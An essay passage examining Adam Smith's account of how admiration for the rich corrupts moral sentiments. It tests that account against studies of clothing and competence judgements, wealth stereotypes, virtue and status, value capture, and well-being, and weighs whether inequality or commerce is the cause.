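Psychologists have since tested parts of this account. DongWon Oh, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov ran nine studies in which people judged the competence of strangers from photographs of their faces. In the rating studies, each face appeared with both richer-looking and poorer-looking clothes, as rated by independent judges. The difference between the clothes was slight, and when the researchers asked other people to describe them, nobody called them notably rich or poor.

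In the first study, 24 students rated the same faces 1.84 points higher on a nine-point scale when the clothes looked richer. The effect appeared even when participants saw the picture for only 129 milliseconds. Across the first seven studies, richer clothes typically improved the ratings of 94 per cent of the faces.

The researchers then tried to get rid of the effect. They told one group that everyone pictured worked in sales at a medium-sized firm in the Midwest and earned about $80,000 a year, but the gap hardly changed, at 1.78 points. They told other groups to ignore the clothes. They also offered $100 to the participant whose ratings came closest to those of people who had not seen the faces with those clothes, and the gap was 0.78 points, the same as in a comparable study with no prize. In the last study, 64 people had to choose the more competent of two faces that earlier raters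 had judged equal. They chose the one in richer clothes 69 per cent of the time, and warning them that competence can't be judged from clothes made no difference.

The salary result matters most for Smith. If participants had been using clothes only as a clue to a person's success, information about jobs and income should have made that clue nearly useless. But the gap stayed almost as large, which suggests that they were not only making a reasonable inference from limited evidence, though some may have ignored what they had read. The gap shrank more in the largest study, with 200 participants, when the researchers removed all the suits and ties and told people to ignore the clothes. It fell to 0.44 points, about a quarter of its original size.

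These studies do not show that attention never helps. In Smith's account, attentive people look at conduct, which a photograph of a face does not show. However hard the participants tried to ignore the clothes, they had almost nothing else to judge by. The studies also concern competence, which is only part of merit, although the researchers found a similar but weaker effect on judgments of trustworthiness. All the faces were men's because, as Princeton SPIA (2019), the university's school of public affairs, explained, people judge the competence of men and women in systematically different ways, which the researchers had not set out to study. The school's notice also mentions school uniforms and hiring without interviews. Both take the clothes out of the decision, which may be more reliable than asking people to overlook them.

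### Competent but cold

Other research counts against Smith, or at least against the simplest version of his claim. The psychologist Susan Fiske and her colleagues have found that people judge social groups mainly on competence (how capable and skilful the members seem) and warmth (how friendly, sincere and trustworthy they seem). People who could not tell wealth from merit should rate the rich highly on both.

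People tend to see the rich as competent but not warm. *Nations' income inequality predicts ambivalence in stereotype content* (Durante, Fiske and colleagues, 2013) analysed 37 samples from five continents, with 3,229 respondents. Respondents rated the groups that people in their own country most often named, and they consistently placed the rich among the groups high in competence and low in warmth. Across the groups in each sample, the average correlation between status and perceived competence was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. The average correlation between status and warmth was 0.27. W. W. Norton's *The Stereotype Content Model*, a textbook figure based on a representative sample of American adults, puts the rich at about 4 for competence and 2.5 for warmth, and the middle class at about 3.8 and 3.6.

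People all over the world seem to credit the rich with ability but not with goodness. Competence and warmth are only a rough fit for Smith's "wisdom" and "virtue", but if we match them, he was right that people mistake wealth for wisdom and wrong that they mistake it for virtue.

Durante and colleagues asked respondents how their society views each group and told them to leave their own beliefs aside. A defender of Smith could therefore reply that people may repeat the common saying that the rich are heartless and still feel flattered when a rich man remembers their name. But Durante, Tablante and Fiske (2017), in *Poor but Warm, Rich but Cold (and Competent)*, found the same pattern in Americans' personal beliefs, including their judgments of a single wealthy individual. They also report that people in more unequal societies see the rich as even colder.

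Smith's better reply is that people can respect the rich without liking them. He says that people admire the rich and excuse their vices, which they can do while thinking them cold. He never says that people think the rich are kind. This reply defends his claim that people admire the rich, but it weakens his claim that they mistake this admiration for respect for virtue, because people who openly call the rich insincere already believe they lack at least one virtue.

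Wu, Bai and Fiske (2018), in *Admired Rich or Resented Rich?*, asked 199 people in China about 22 social groups. The rich scored 3.50 out of 5 for competence and 2.46 for warmth. Envy towards them scored 4.41, well above admiration at 3.26, and contempt was as high as admiration. Smith had supposed that people do not envy those far above them, but these participants thought that people do.

Wu and colleagues then asked Americans and Chinese people about particular kinds of rich people and found that the stereotypes differed by group. In China, a cluster of groups that included entrepreneurs and chief executives scored 3.90 for competence and attracted considerable admiration. The children of the rich and of government officials scored 2.02 and attracted more contempt than admiration. Americans saw doctors and entrepreneurs as competent and fairly warm, but oil tycoons and bankers as competent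 and cold. The researchers suspect that Americans care whether people made their money in harmless ways. If so, these Americans are judging the rich by how they made their fortunes, which Smith thought most people fail to do. But they were answering a questionnaire that asked them to consider one group at a time and gave them time to think.

Wu and colleagues found a different pattern in their last study, which used an implicit measure, a quick sorting task that paired words for the rich with words for competence or warmth. Both the 90 Americans and the 106 Chinese participants associated competence more readily with the rich than with a comparison group, which was the middle class for the Americans and the working class for the Chinese. Neither nationality reliably associated the rich with warmth or coldness. When asked directly, the same Americans rated the rich as no more competent than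 the middle class and much colder. Their quick associations were therefore more favourable to the rich than their considered answers. This is close to Smith's contrast between inattentive and careful observers, although quick associations are again weak evidence of respect.

### Whether virtue earns respect too

Smith thought that virtue had few steady admirers. In *Does virtue lead to status?*, Bai, Ho and Yan (2019) tested whether good conduct raises a person's standing independently of competence, which earns respect, and dominance, which works through fear. In one preregistered experiment, people gave higher status to those who behaved virtuously and lower status to those who behaved selfishly. In another, virtue made people admire the actor, which raised his status even when he was incompetent.

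These results suggest that Smith was too pessimistic about how many people admire virtue. But in the first experiment, participants who were high in moral character themselves responded most strongly to the virtuous person, which fits his claim that the wise and virtuous are the chief admirers of wisdom and virtue.

In *How Virtue, Competence, and Dominance Conjointly Shape Status Attainment at Work*, Bai, Lin and colleagues (2024) later studied how the different qualities combine. They first had 537 American workers each describe a colleague. The highest status went to colleagues who combined virtue and competence with little dominance, and a separate sample of 988 workers gave the same result. Two preregistered experiments using written scenarios, with about 790 people each, confirmed that the combinations differ in how much status they bring. One weakness is that each worker in the first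 sample rated both the colleague's virtue and status, so people may have given high marks for everything to someone they liked.

Colleagues also see one another's conduct every day, and the people in the experiments read a description of it, so both groups were attentive observers in the terms of the numerical example. Smith worried about spectators who know little about a person except that he is rich. None of these studies asked people to choose between a virtuous poor man and a rich man of doubtful character.

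How a person gained status also seems to matter to others when they know about it. *Individuals who seek status through dominance are more likely to be deceived*, a preprint, describes an experiment in which 151 participants could lie to an opponent for their own gain. They lied less to opponents who had gained high status through virtue than to those who had gained it through competence or dominance. They felt admiration and respect for the virtuous and competent opponents, and anger and disgust towards the dominant ones. The experimenters told participants how each opponent had gained status, which a stranger's house or car does not reveal.

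Even visible good conduct can be hard to interpret, because people can fake it. Bai, Ho and Liu, in *Do status incentives undermine morality-based status attainment?*, found in two experiments and a survey that good deeds earn a person less status when he stands to gain status from them, because observers doubt his sincerity. Wealth is less open to this doubt. A man who buys a yacht to impress his neighbours still owns it, but if he gives to charity to impress them, they may reasonably doubt his generosity.

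## What the pursuit of esteem does to the person who pursues it

Anyone who wants esteem has to get it from spectators who respect wealth and often mistake it for merit. In the later paragraphs of *Of the Corruption of Our Moral Sentiments*, Smith describes people who adapt to these spectators. Most only copy the clothes and manners of the rich, but a few eventually commit murder.

### Fashion and the imitation of vice

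Smith says that people imitate the rich and the great because they admire them, which is why the great can set the fashion. Others copy their dress, style of conversation and bearing, and even their vices and follies. Most men are proud to resemble the great in the very qualities that disgrace them.

Smith does not explain why admiring someone's fortune should lead anyone to copy his faults, but the confusion between wealth and merit suggests a reason. A clerk who knew that he admired only a lord's houses would have no reason to copy the lord's drinking. If he thinks he admires the lord himself, anything the lord does may seem to be part of what makes him admirable. The lord's vices are also easier to copy than his wealth, since the clerk can get drunk and keep people waiting but will never own a park.

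Vain men make a show of fashionable vices that they privately disapprove of and may not even have. They are also ashamed of unfashionable virtues that they practise and respect in secret. A man who spent Saturday evening reading to his grandmother might tell his colleagues on Monday that he was too drunk to remember it. Smith calls such people hypocrites of wealth and greatness, and compares them with hypocrites of religion and virtue. Unlike religious hypocrites, they may pretend to be worse than they are, because hypocrites of both kinds pretend to have whatever qualities their audience respects.

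In a group of such men, each would boast of his vices and hide his decent habits, so they would all overestimate how much profligacy there was and how much the others admired it. Smith does not draw this inference, but it would help explain how a fashion for vice can last among people who mostly dislike it.

Other vain men pretend to be rich. They take on the carriages and splendid living of their superiors without considering that these things are praiseworthy, if at all, only in someone who needs them and can easily pay for them. Many a poor man, Smith says, "places his glory in being thought rich". The follies required to keep up that reputation soon reduce him to beggary, which leaves him even less like the people he copies than he was when he started.

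### Means, praise and values

The decline Smith describes combines three changes that can happen separately. People who seek esteem may change how they seek it, what they want praise for, or what they value. Suppose a young surgeon wants people to respect her for curing patients. If she falsifies her results to win their respect, she has changed how she seeks esteem, though she still wants a reputation for curing people. If a magazine praises her for having famous patients, and she enjoys the praise and seeks more of it while thinking it silly, she has changed what she wants praise for. If she comes to believe that having famous patients is what makes a surgeon good, she has changed what she values.

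Smith's ambitious man has changed his methods, cheating his way upwards, while the vain man has changed what he wants praise for. Smith says less about changes in values. The men who take pride in copying the vices of the great may have come to value those vices, or they may only enjoy the attention.

According to Smith, the vain man still knows what deserves approval, but his love of praise no longer depends on that knowledge. Such men, he writes, "desire to be praised for what they themselves do not think praiseworthy." This is stranger than a student enjoying a top mark for a friend's essay. The student did not write the essay, but he does think a good essay deserves a good mark. A man who boasts of an affair he never had wants praise for something he neither did nor thinks worth doing.

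His shame has changed in the same way. It now depends on the audience's opinion instead of his own, so he is ashamed of virtues he respects.

This is a corruption of moral sentiments even though the man's moral opinions are sound, because Smith's subject is feeling, and a person can hold the right opinions while feeling proud and ashamed of the wrong things. The opinions still have some effect, since the vain man keeps practising his virtues in private. Smith does not say how long a person can go on this way, but a man whose friends have praised him for ten years for something he thinks worthless may eventually stop thinking it worthless.

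### Value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people whose values have changed in something like this way. He sets three conditions for value capture: a person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still forming; their surroundings offer an explicit and usually simplified version of some value, often a number; and that version, unaltered, comes to dominate their reasoning in that part of life.

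Nguyen's opening example is a couple on a long European holiday who wore Fitbits, wristbands that count steps. They would not go to the opera with their friend because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not met the day's goal. Nguyen guesses that they never consciously decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship. He objects only to some uses of step counters. A woman is still in charge of hers if she wears it for a few months, asks herself whether she feels any better, and would throw it away if she did not.

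His main case comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied how a magazine's rankings affected American law schools. Many schools had distinctive missions, such as serving poor communities nearby. Pursuing these missions lowered a school's ranking, which quickly reduced donations and student interest, so most schools abandoned their missions. The administrators may have done this without changing their own values. Most prospective students, however, seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake and assumed that the point was to get into the "best" school on the list. In the terms used for the surgeon, the administrators changed what their schools sought praise for, while the students changed their values or never worked them out.

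Nguyen's account resembles Smith's in that a mark everyone can see displaces something harder to see. But Smith's vain man is divided against himself, because he admires one thing and wants applause for another. Nguyen's captured people need not be divided, a point he makes to distinguish his view from theories of alienation. Someone who cares only about money can be energetic and wholehearted, and Nguyen describes such people as simplified.

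Nguyen also describes a partial form, which he calls application capture. An academic may say all his life that he cares about truth and understanding, yet judge his articles by their citation counts. His stated values have not changed, but the counts now determine how he applies them. Smith's inattentive spectator fits this description better than the vain man, because he says he respects merit but uses wealth to decide who has it. The vain man does not fit because he can still recognise a virtue, which is why he knows what to hide.

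Nguyen and Smith also explain the attraction differently. Nguyen thinks numbers appeal to people because they are clear and familiar, and because pursuing a standard measure is easy to justify to others. Smith thinks people pursue wealth and fashion because others approve of them, and people can follow a fashion without any number to measure it. Either explanation fits one of Nguyen's cases, the United Nations' ranking of countries by quality of life. Its authors warned at length that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, but governments largely ignored them and worked hard to climb it, although a higher place brought no concrete reward. The governments may have liked the clarity of a rank, or they may have wanted other governments to think well of them.

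The harms also differ. Nguyen does not think value capture is always wrong, because a ready-made goal can motivate people who would otherwise stay on the sofa. He objects that institutions design measures they can collect and compare on a large scale, and that these fit particular people badly. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty and was miserable. He began to enjoy it only when he looked for elegant climbs instead. His pursuit of difficulty harmed only himself, whereas Smith's ambitious people also injure others.

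Nguyen has heard many people say that they put on a step counter for the sake of health or happiness, and found years later that they had forgotten the larger goal. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that a person can lose sight of what he valued without deciding to give it up, so the vain man's judgement might not last.

### The ambitious man's calculation

Smith's worst case is the candidate for the highest positions, who abandons virtue because gaining power sometimes requires the opposite. He tells himself that once he is at the top, he will command such respect and behave with such propriety and grace that people will forget how he got there. In many governments he will also be above the law, so he need not fear punishment if he wins. He therefore tries fraud, lies and intrigue, and sometimes murder, rebellion or civil war.

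Much of this calculation agrees with Smith's claim that spectators readily excuse the great. If he is right, an ambitious man might reasonably expect the public to overlook some fraud.

Smith answers first that most who make these attempts fail, and usually get only the disgraceful punishment they deserve. Those who succeed, he says, are "always most miserably disappointed", because they wanted honour, which he adds they often understood very badly. A man who wanted only ease could enjoy a stolen palace, since its beds would be as soft as if he had inherited it, but honour is harder to steal. A man who buys a war hero's medal and wears it in the street may get salutes, but he knows they are for something he did not do.

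Smith's usurper tries to forget what he did through lavish spending, debauchery, the hurry of public business and war. He cannot, and because he remembers it, he believes that "other people must likewise remember it". He may have the bought flattery of the great and the learned and the sincere cheers of the common people, and still imagine disgrace following close behind him.

Smith's example is Julius Caesar, who won a civil war against his rival Pompey at the battle of Pharsalia. Smith says Caesar was bold enough to dismiss his guards but could not dismiss his suspicions. When Caesar pardoned an opponent, Marcellus, at the senate's request, he told the senators that he knew of plots against his life but was content to die, because he had lived long enough for nature and for glory. Smith replies that Caesar may have lived long enough for nature, but that a man who felt deadly resentment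 from people whose favour he wanted, and whom he still wished to think of as friends, "had certainly lived too long for real glory".

### Does remorse always come?

Smith says that the memory "never fails" to pursue the guilty man, but Caesar's case does not show this. Caesar suspected that senators wanted to kill him, and a group of them killed him in 44 BC. His suspicions were accurate, and a man with no conscience could have had them. The example is good evidence that someone can win supreme power and lose the esteem of his equals, but much weaker evidence that he will condemn himself.

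In Smith's argument, the memory of a crime can spoil an honour in two ways. The usurper may think that he does not deserve the honour, which will trouble him only if he still has some love of praiseworthiness, the desire to deserve approval. Or he may think that other people remember his crime and despise him while they applaud. This will trouble anyone who loves praise, but only if he believes that they know and mind. If he poisoned his rival secretly, or if the crowd has forgiven him, his love of praise gives him no reason for regret.

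Smith gives a good reason to expect remorse in people who still want to deserve their honours. He thought most people want this to some degree, as well as wanting praise, so if he was right, remorse should be common. But some people who murder their way to a throne may not feel it. People with strong consciences are more likely to turn back on the way, so those who reach the throne are probably less troubled than the average person would be in their place.

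A usurper's outward behaviour does not settle whether he feels guilt. Smith treats extravagance, debauchery and war as attempts to forget what he has done, but a ruler who felt no guilt might spend money and start wars because he enjoyed them. Smith does not say how an observer could tell the two rulers apart. He writes confidently of the "avenging furies of shame and remorse" because he is imagining how a person with ordinary moral feelings would feel in the usurper's place, but by Smith's own account of sympathy, the usurper may feel something else.

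### The poor man's son

Smith had described a different disappointment thirty years earlier, in *Of the Beauty Which the Appearance of Utility Bestows*, the opening chapter of Part IV. A poor man's son, "whom Heaven in its anger has visited with ambition", admires the condition of the rich. He finds his father's cottage too small. He dislikes walking and sees his superiors riding in carriages. He is naturally lazy and thinks a crowd of servants would save him much trouble. He imagines that if he had all this, he would sit still and be content.

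Smith describes a poor man's son who pursues wealth and greatness. In the first month he works harder than he would have had to in a lifetime without them. He labours night and day to outdo his competitors, serves people he hates and flatters people he despises. In old age, ill and bitter about his enemies and ungrateful friends, he finds that wealth and greatness are "mere trinkets of frivolous utility", no better at bringing ease or peace of mind than tweezer-cases, the little sets of grooming tools that gentlemen carried. Smith writes that riches keep off the summer shower but not the winter storm, and leave their owner as exposed as before to fear, sorrow, disease and death.

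The chapter describes people's habit of valuing a clever means above the end it serves. Smith gives the example of a man who sells a watch because it loses two minutes a day and pays fifty guineas for one that loses less than a minute in a fortnight. He is often no more punctual afterwards, because he cared more about having a perfect machine than about knowing the time. Smith thinks people admire palaces and retinues for much the same reason.

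The son has flattered people he despised, but Smith does not accuse him of any crime, and he has no guilty memories. He is disappointed because the palace does not make him comfortable or calm, while the usurper is disappointed because he cannot enjoy the honour he got. Knowing more about palaces might have kept the son at home, but it would not have helped the usurper, who never wanted the palace for its comforts.

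The two accounts seem to conflict. In the chapter on corruption, Smith says that the ambitious man always pursues honour, never ease or pleasure, whereas the poor man's son thinks he is working for ease. Most of the conflict disappears if the son misunderstands his own motives, and Smith gives some grounds for thinking he does. He says that a man alone on a desert island might doubt whether a palace or a box of small gadgets would add more to his happiness. The palace's one advantage is that in society it better satisfies "that love of distinction so natural to man", because onlookers see at once what it is good for and applaud its owner. On this reading, the son also wants distinction, but mistakes that desire for a wish for servants and a carriage.

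Smith's accounts of how spectators see the rich are not fully consistent. In the chapter on ambition, spectators picture the life of the great as almost perfectly happy, but in the chapter with the poor man's son, the spectator does not even imagine that the rich are happier than other people, and admires them for having more means of happiness. Smith kept both accounts through every edition and did not reconcile them.

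Smith also judges the two failures differently. He says the bitter view of riches that the son reaches in old age comes to everyone in sickness or low spirits, and that in better health people find the palaces beautiful again. He thinks it is good that nature deceives them, because the deception keeps them working and led them to farm the land, found cities and improve the sciences. So the son's wasted life may do other people some good, but Smith offers no such consolation for the man who starts a civil war.

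### Respect from peers and income

If people want wealth mainly for the respect it brings, respect should matter more to their happiness than money does. *The Local-Ladder Effect* (Anderson, Kraus and colleagues, *Psychological Science*, 2012) tested this in four studies. The studies compared socioeconomic status, measured by income and sometimes education, with sociometric status, the respect and admiration a person has in face-to-face groups such as friends or colleagues. They measured well-being by asking about life satisfaction and about good and bad feelings.

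The first study covered 80 members of 12 student groups, who rated one another as well as themselves. Students whose standing in their group was one standard deviation higher had well-being that was 0.35 of a standard deviation higher on average. The figure for family income was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. A survey of 315 American adults gave a similar result, and respect still predicted well-being after the researchers controlled for how outgoing people were. The link seemed to depend largely on feeling accepted. When the researchers controlled for acceptance, the coefficient for respect fell from 0.30 to 0.09 and was no longer statistically significant.

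Another of the studies followed 116 business students from a month before graduation to nine months after it. Their average household income rose from the $35,001–$50,000 band to the $75,001–$100,000 band, while their average life satisfaction barely changed, from 5.07 to 5.12. Those who gained standing when they moved from their class to their workplace tended to become happier, and those who lost standing tended to become less happy. However, the students rated their own standing, and someone who is happy for another reason may also think their colleagues admire them.

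Only an experiment could rule this out, and the one in the original paper did not replicate. The researchers asked 228 people to compare themselves with someone at the very top or the very bottom of a ladder of respect or of wealth. Those who compared themselves with people whom nobody respected reported higher well-being, while comparison with poorer people made no difference. *Many labs 2* (2018) repeated this experiment along with 27 other published findings, giving each to about half of its samples, which totalled 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories. FORRT's *The Local-Ladder Effect*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, reports that the difference between the groups was 0.57 of a standard deviation in the original study and 0.04 in the opposite direction in the replication.

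Anderson and Hildreth (2024), in *Status and subjective well-being*, suggest that the instructions may have backfired, because thinking about an admired person may have made participants feel admired themselves. They tried a more direct method, telling 226 students, falsely, that their teammates had rated their status at either 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the rest of the team had typically received a 4 or a 6. Students given the higher rating reported greater well-being, which supports a causal effect. Students were also happier when they believed their teammates had received lower ratings. Those who alone had a 6 were happiest (0.33 on a standardised score), ahead of those in teams where everyone had a 6 (0.08), and those who alone had a 4 were least happy (−0.41).

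A second experiment, with 405 students, partly replicated this result. Among students who received only the feedback, those told that they alone had a low rating were the only group that differed clearly from the others (−0.42). Other students first wrote about the values that mattered most to them, an exercise psychologists use to make people less anxious about their standing, but it did not help those who alone had a low rating (−0.39). These results fit Smith's remark that people dread contempt as well as desire respect, although a false score in a laboratory is only mild contempt.

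Surveys outside America also link well-being more closely to respect than to income. In *Psychological well-being and social status in China and Germany*, Renner, Giese and colleagues found that life satisfaction was more closely related to sociometric status than to socioeconomic status among 313 people in China and 1,307 in Germany. All of these studies measure respect but not what earned it, so a vain man whose friends admired him for debauchery he had made up would score as well as an equally admired honest man.

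Money can also bring respect, though. In one experiment by Mahadevan, Gregg and Sedikides (2021), participants in the condition with higher socioeconomic status also had more respect from peers and higher self-esteem. The increase in respect helped explain the increase in self-esteem, as Smith would have expected.

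## When virtue and fortune part, and whether the corruption can be cured

Smith did not expect most people who want esteem to lie or kill for it. Before he turns to fashion and crime, he spends two paragraphs on where honest conduct helps a person succeed and where it does not. The difference depends mostly on who decides whether that person succeeds. Scholars who disagree about what Smith thought caused the corruption, and whether he hoped to cure it, must also explain these paragraphs.

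### Neighbours and equals

Smith writes that in the middling and lower stations of life, the roads to virtue and to fortune are "happily in most cases, very nearly the same". People in ordinary trades and professions need real ability, and those who combine it with prudent, just and temperate conduct seldom fail. They are never great enough to be above the law, so fear of it makes them respect at least the more important rules of justice. Their success also almost always depends on the good opinion of their neighbours and equals, who seldom think well of someone who behaves badly.

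Smith says that honesty is therefore the best policy in these stations, and he takes comfort from the fact that most people live in them. But he says virtue leads only to "such fortune, at least, as men in such stations can reasonably expect to acquire", which covers a grocer who wants a bigger shop but perhaps not one who wants to become a great landowner. He also admits that able people sometimes succeed despite bad conduct, although their vices always count against them to some extent.

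The chapter on ambition gives another reason why ordinary people have to rely on merit. A private man who copies the polished manners of the great earns a double share of contempt, because nobody thought him worth looking at. Unlike a nobleman, he has to acquire his own dependants, and he can support them only by the labour of his body and the activity of his mind. So he has to know his profession better than others do, work harder at it and take on difficult tasks in public view.

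Yet Smith still thinks ambition can do harm. If the same man has spirit and feels held back by his situation, he looks forward with satisfaction to a disaster such as a foreign war or civil conflict, because it may give him a chance to distinguish himself by his real courage and skill.

Smith defined the corruption as giving respect to the wrong people, which a man can do without ever cheating anybody. This mostly explains how admiration for the rich can be the most universal cause of corruption even if most people live where virtue pays. A baker may give full weight for forty years because his customers would notice if he didn't, and still think an earl a better man than the honest carter next door. His neighbours keep his dealings honest, but they probably admire the earl too, and nothing in his trade corrects the mistake.

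### The favour of a prince

At court and in the drawing-rooms of the great, success depends on what Smith calls the "fanciful and foolish favour" of vain, ignorant superiors. Flatterers and liars often do better there than people of merit, because the ability to please counts for more than the ability to serve.

Smith blames this partly on peace. When no danger is near, a prince wants only to be amused. He thinks he hardly needs anyone's services, or that the people who amuse him could serve him well enough if he did. In peacetime he may go for years without learning that his favourite general cannot command an army, whereas a shopkeeper who hired an amusing but incompetent bookkeeper would find out at the end of the quarter.

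Smith's example is the duke of Sully, who had been chief minister to Henry IV of France. Henry's son, Louis XIII, called the old man to court to advise him in an emergency. Sully saw the favourites whispering to one another and smiling at his unfashionable appearance. He told the king that when Henry had done him the honour of consulting him, Henry first ordered the buffoons of the court to leave the room.

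Smith tells the story to show how courtiers despise serious ability, but it also shows that a court need not work this way. Henry outranked Sully as much as Louis did, yet, if we believe Sully, he knew whose advice he needed and sent the others out. Even Louis sent for Sully when the king was in trouble. A superior can reward merit if he can recognise it and has a reason to care about it, and Smith's complaint applies mainly to superiors who lack that ability or that reason.

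Smith's earlier chapter on ambition is more favourable to courts than this one. He says there that in all governments, even monarchies, men educated in the middle and lower ranks generally hold the highest offices. They rise by industry and ability, despite the jealousy of people born above them, because the nobility has no taste for long and difficult work. Smith kept this passage in 1790, when he added the complaint about flattery. Both passages might be true if princes choose their companions for amusement but their officials for ability. However, Smith does not say so, and his remark about "success and preferment" at court seems to cover offices as well as social favour.

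Smith is more consistent about whom people admire. He says Louis XIV won his reputation as the perfect prince first by being the most powerful king in Europe, and then by his looks, voice and way of walking. The king's other talents were not much above mediocre. People watched him even though able ministers may have run much of his government.

### The village and the city

Smith had already considered how being watched affects conduct when he discussed religious instruction in Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*. There he compares a man of rank with a man of low condition. A whole society watches the man of rank, so he has to watch himself and dares not do anything that would discredit him. The man of low condition is in a similar position as long as he stays in a country village, where his neighbours notice how he behaves and he has a reputation to lose. When he moves to a great city, nobody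 attends to his conduct, so he is very likely to neglect it himself and fall into every sort of low vice.

He can escape this obscurity, Smith says, by joining a small religious sect. The other members care about his conduct because it affects the whole sect's reputation, and they can expel him if he misbehaves. Smith reports that the morals of such sects are remarkably regular and often disagreeably strict. Joining makes the new member no richer and perhaps no wiser, but people now know him and care whether he gets drunk. Smith gives no figures, and sober people may have been more likely to join sects to begin with.

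A person who is watched will try to satisfy whatever standards the watchers have, so being watched does not necessarily make him good. In the same discussion, Smith says that societies with settled ranks always have two systems of morality, a strict one that the common people admire and a loose one that people of fashion prefer. The loose system excuses luxury, drinking and sexual adventures, as long as they are not grossly indecent and do not lead to falsehood or injustice. A man of rank can therefore be openly dissolute even when he is closely watched.

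Smith explains the two systems by how much damage vice does. One week of dissipation can ruin a poor workman for ever, while a gentleman may survive several years of it. In 1790 he instead blamed admiration for wealth when he explained why people condemn a poor man's lapse more harshly than a rich man's habits. The explanation from damage does not depend on admiration, because people condemn a vice according to the damage it does among people like themselves. But it cannot explain why an ordinary man would be proud to copy a lord's vices when he has been told all his life that they would ruin him, so Smith still needs admiration to explain that.

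### What the cases have in common

Smith's cases differ in how much the judge knows, how far the judge stands above the person judged, and whether anyone can check that person's conduct, though Smith does not list these as conditions.

| Person judged | Who judges | What the judge can check | What Smith expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradesman | Neighbours and equals | His work and dealings over many years | Fairly honest conduct |
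| Courtier in peacetime | A prince far above him | Whether he is good company | Flattery and falsehood |
| Poor man in a village | Neighbours | His daily behaviour | Some care for his reputation |
| Poor man in a great city | Nobody | Nothing | Neglect and vice |
| Member of a small sect | Fellow members | His daily behaviour | Strict, sometimes harsh morals |

These conditions usually occur together, because equals tend to live near one another and know one another's business, so we cannot tell from the examples exactly how much each one matters. But either can occur without the other. If two strangers of the same income meet over a second-hand car, and the buyer cannot tell a good engine from a bad one, their equality will do little to keep the seller honest. Henry IV, on the other hand, was his minister's superior and still knew his worth. Knowledge therefore seems to protect merit better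 than equality does.

Equality may still help in another way, by limiting how much anyone can gain from pleasing one particular person. Smith makes a similar point about the clergy, also in Book V. In Presbyterian churches the livings, or paid posts, were worth roughly the same, so although a patron still had more power than a minister, the minister had little reason to flatter him in the hope of a better post. Smith thought that such ministers tried to win their patrons' favour by learning, regular lives and diligent work.

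Later research is consistent with what Smith says about equals but hardly tests it. The workers Bai and colleagues surveyed respected virtue in the people they worked with, but the researchers did not compare their workplaces with ones where a single ignorant superior handed out the rewards.

### Does inequality cause it?

Smith's conditions explain when admiration for the rich does most harm, but not what he thought produced it. Rasmussen (2016), in *Adam Smith on What Is Wrong with Economic Inequality*, argues that Smith saw both benefits and harms in inequality. Smith thought a high degree of inequality was inevitable in a flourishing commercial society, and that some of it was useful because it encouraged people to produce and helped keep politics stable. But he also thought extreme inequality leads people to sympathize more fully and readily with the rich than with the poor. On Rasmussen's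 reading, this distortion then damages both morality and happiness.

Rasmussen separates this worry from the problem of poverty. A government could feed and house everybody and still leave them admiring a few people with enormous fortunes. He made the argument to a wider public in an *Atlantic* article, *The problem with inequality, according to Adam Smith* (Rasmussen 2016), which begins with Barack Obama's claim in a 2013 speech that growing inequality was the defining challenge of the time. Rasmussen thinks Smith's worries differed from those that dominate the present debate.

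The paragraph on middling stations gives this reading some support. Smith expects decent conduct where people depend on their equals and flattery where they depend on someone far above them, so a society with fewer large gaps in rank should have less flattery. He also thought North America showed some of the benefits of equality. AdamSmithWorks' *Equality, Wealth, and Power and the Need for Civil Government*, an essay on a website devoted to Smith, quotes his remark in *The Wealth of Nations* that the English colonists were more equal than people in the mother country and had more "republican" manners. Smith does not say that they admired the rich any less, though it would be natural to expect it. The essay attributes the colonies' success to their political institutions as well as their economic ones, so equality may not be the only cause.

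But Smith usually describes the causes in the opposite order. He says that the distinction of ranks is founded on people's disposition to go along with the passions of the rich and powerful. He also thinks that people need very little inequality to start competing for position. "Place", he says, divides the wives of aldermen, by which he means that women whose husbands held the same office quarrelled over who sat at the head of the table. Extreme inequality could still make matters worse, but it cannot be the origin of a rivalry that already exists among people of the same rank.

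### Does commerce cause it?

Other scholars put more weight on commercial society. Liu says that Ryan Hanley and the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson find in passages like this one a critique close to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's, in which the love of recognition is both the "animating passion" of commercial societies and the source of their corruption. Rousseau had argued in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755) that civilised people live in the opinion of others and depend on it even for their sense of existing. Smith knew the book well and had translated parts of it for a review in 1756.

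This reading can draw on a good deal in Smith. He says that people pursue wealth chiefly to be noticed and approved of, and that this pursuit has caused all the "rapine and injustice" that greed and ambition brought into the world. Commerce also gives far more people hope of becoming rich. In a society where a poor man's son could never own a carriage, he might have admired carriages without spending his life trying to get one.

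For Rousseau, a person who depends on other people's opinion has already lost something important. That view is hard to reconcile with what Smith says about ordinary trades, where the love of recognition protects virtue because a tradesman stays honest partly to keep his neighbours' good opinion. The corruption is worst in the courts of princes, which were full of flatterers long before commercial society. Commerce might even reduce it by letting more people earn a living from many customers instead of one patron. Smith seems to think the harm depends on whose opinion a person relies on and how that opinion is formed.

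Like Paul Sagar (2022), Liu thinks Smith was illustrating a "universal feature of the human psyche" more than lamenting what commerce or inequality does to morals. She reports that Sagar emphasizes Smith's claims that the disposition to admire the rich and great is the most "universal" cause of corruption and that its effects have been "the complaint of moralists in all ages".

Smith's remark that moralists in all ages have made this complaint is strong evidence against blaming commerce, since people could not have complained for two thousand years about something modern trade produced. His examples, which come from Rome and royal courts, also fit. The remark is weaker evidence against Rasmussen, because every age that produced moralists also had rich and poor people, and the complaint could be so old because inequality is just as old.

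In *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith describes one kind of society without rich people. Among hunters, he says, everyone is equally poor, and authority rests only on age and personal qualities, which are feeble foundations for it. Wealth carries more authority among shepherds than in any later stage of society, because a chief with great herds can use them only to feed a thousand followers, who then have to obey him. A much richer man in a commercial country may not be able to command a dozen people. These passages are weak evidence about disinterested admiration, since they concern obedience and the followers depend on the chief for food. But they suggest that Smith thought wealth could not command respect where nobody had much of it, and that he did not think its power over people had grown with commerce.

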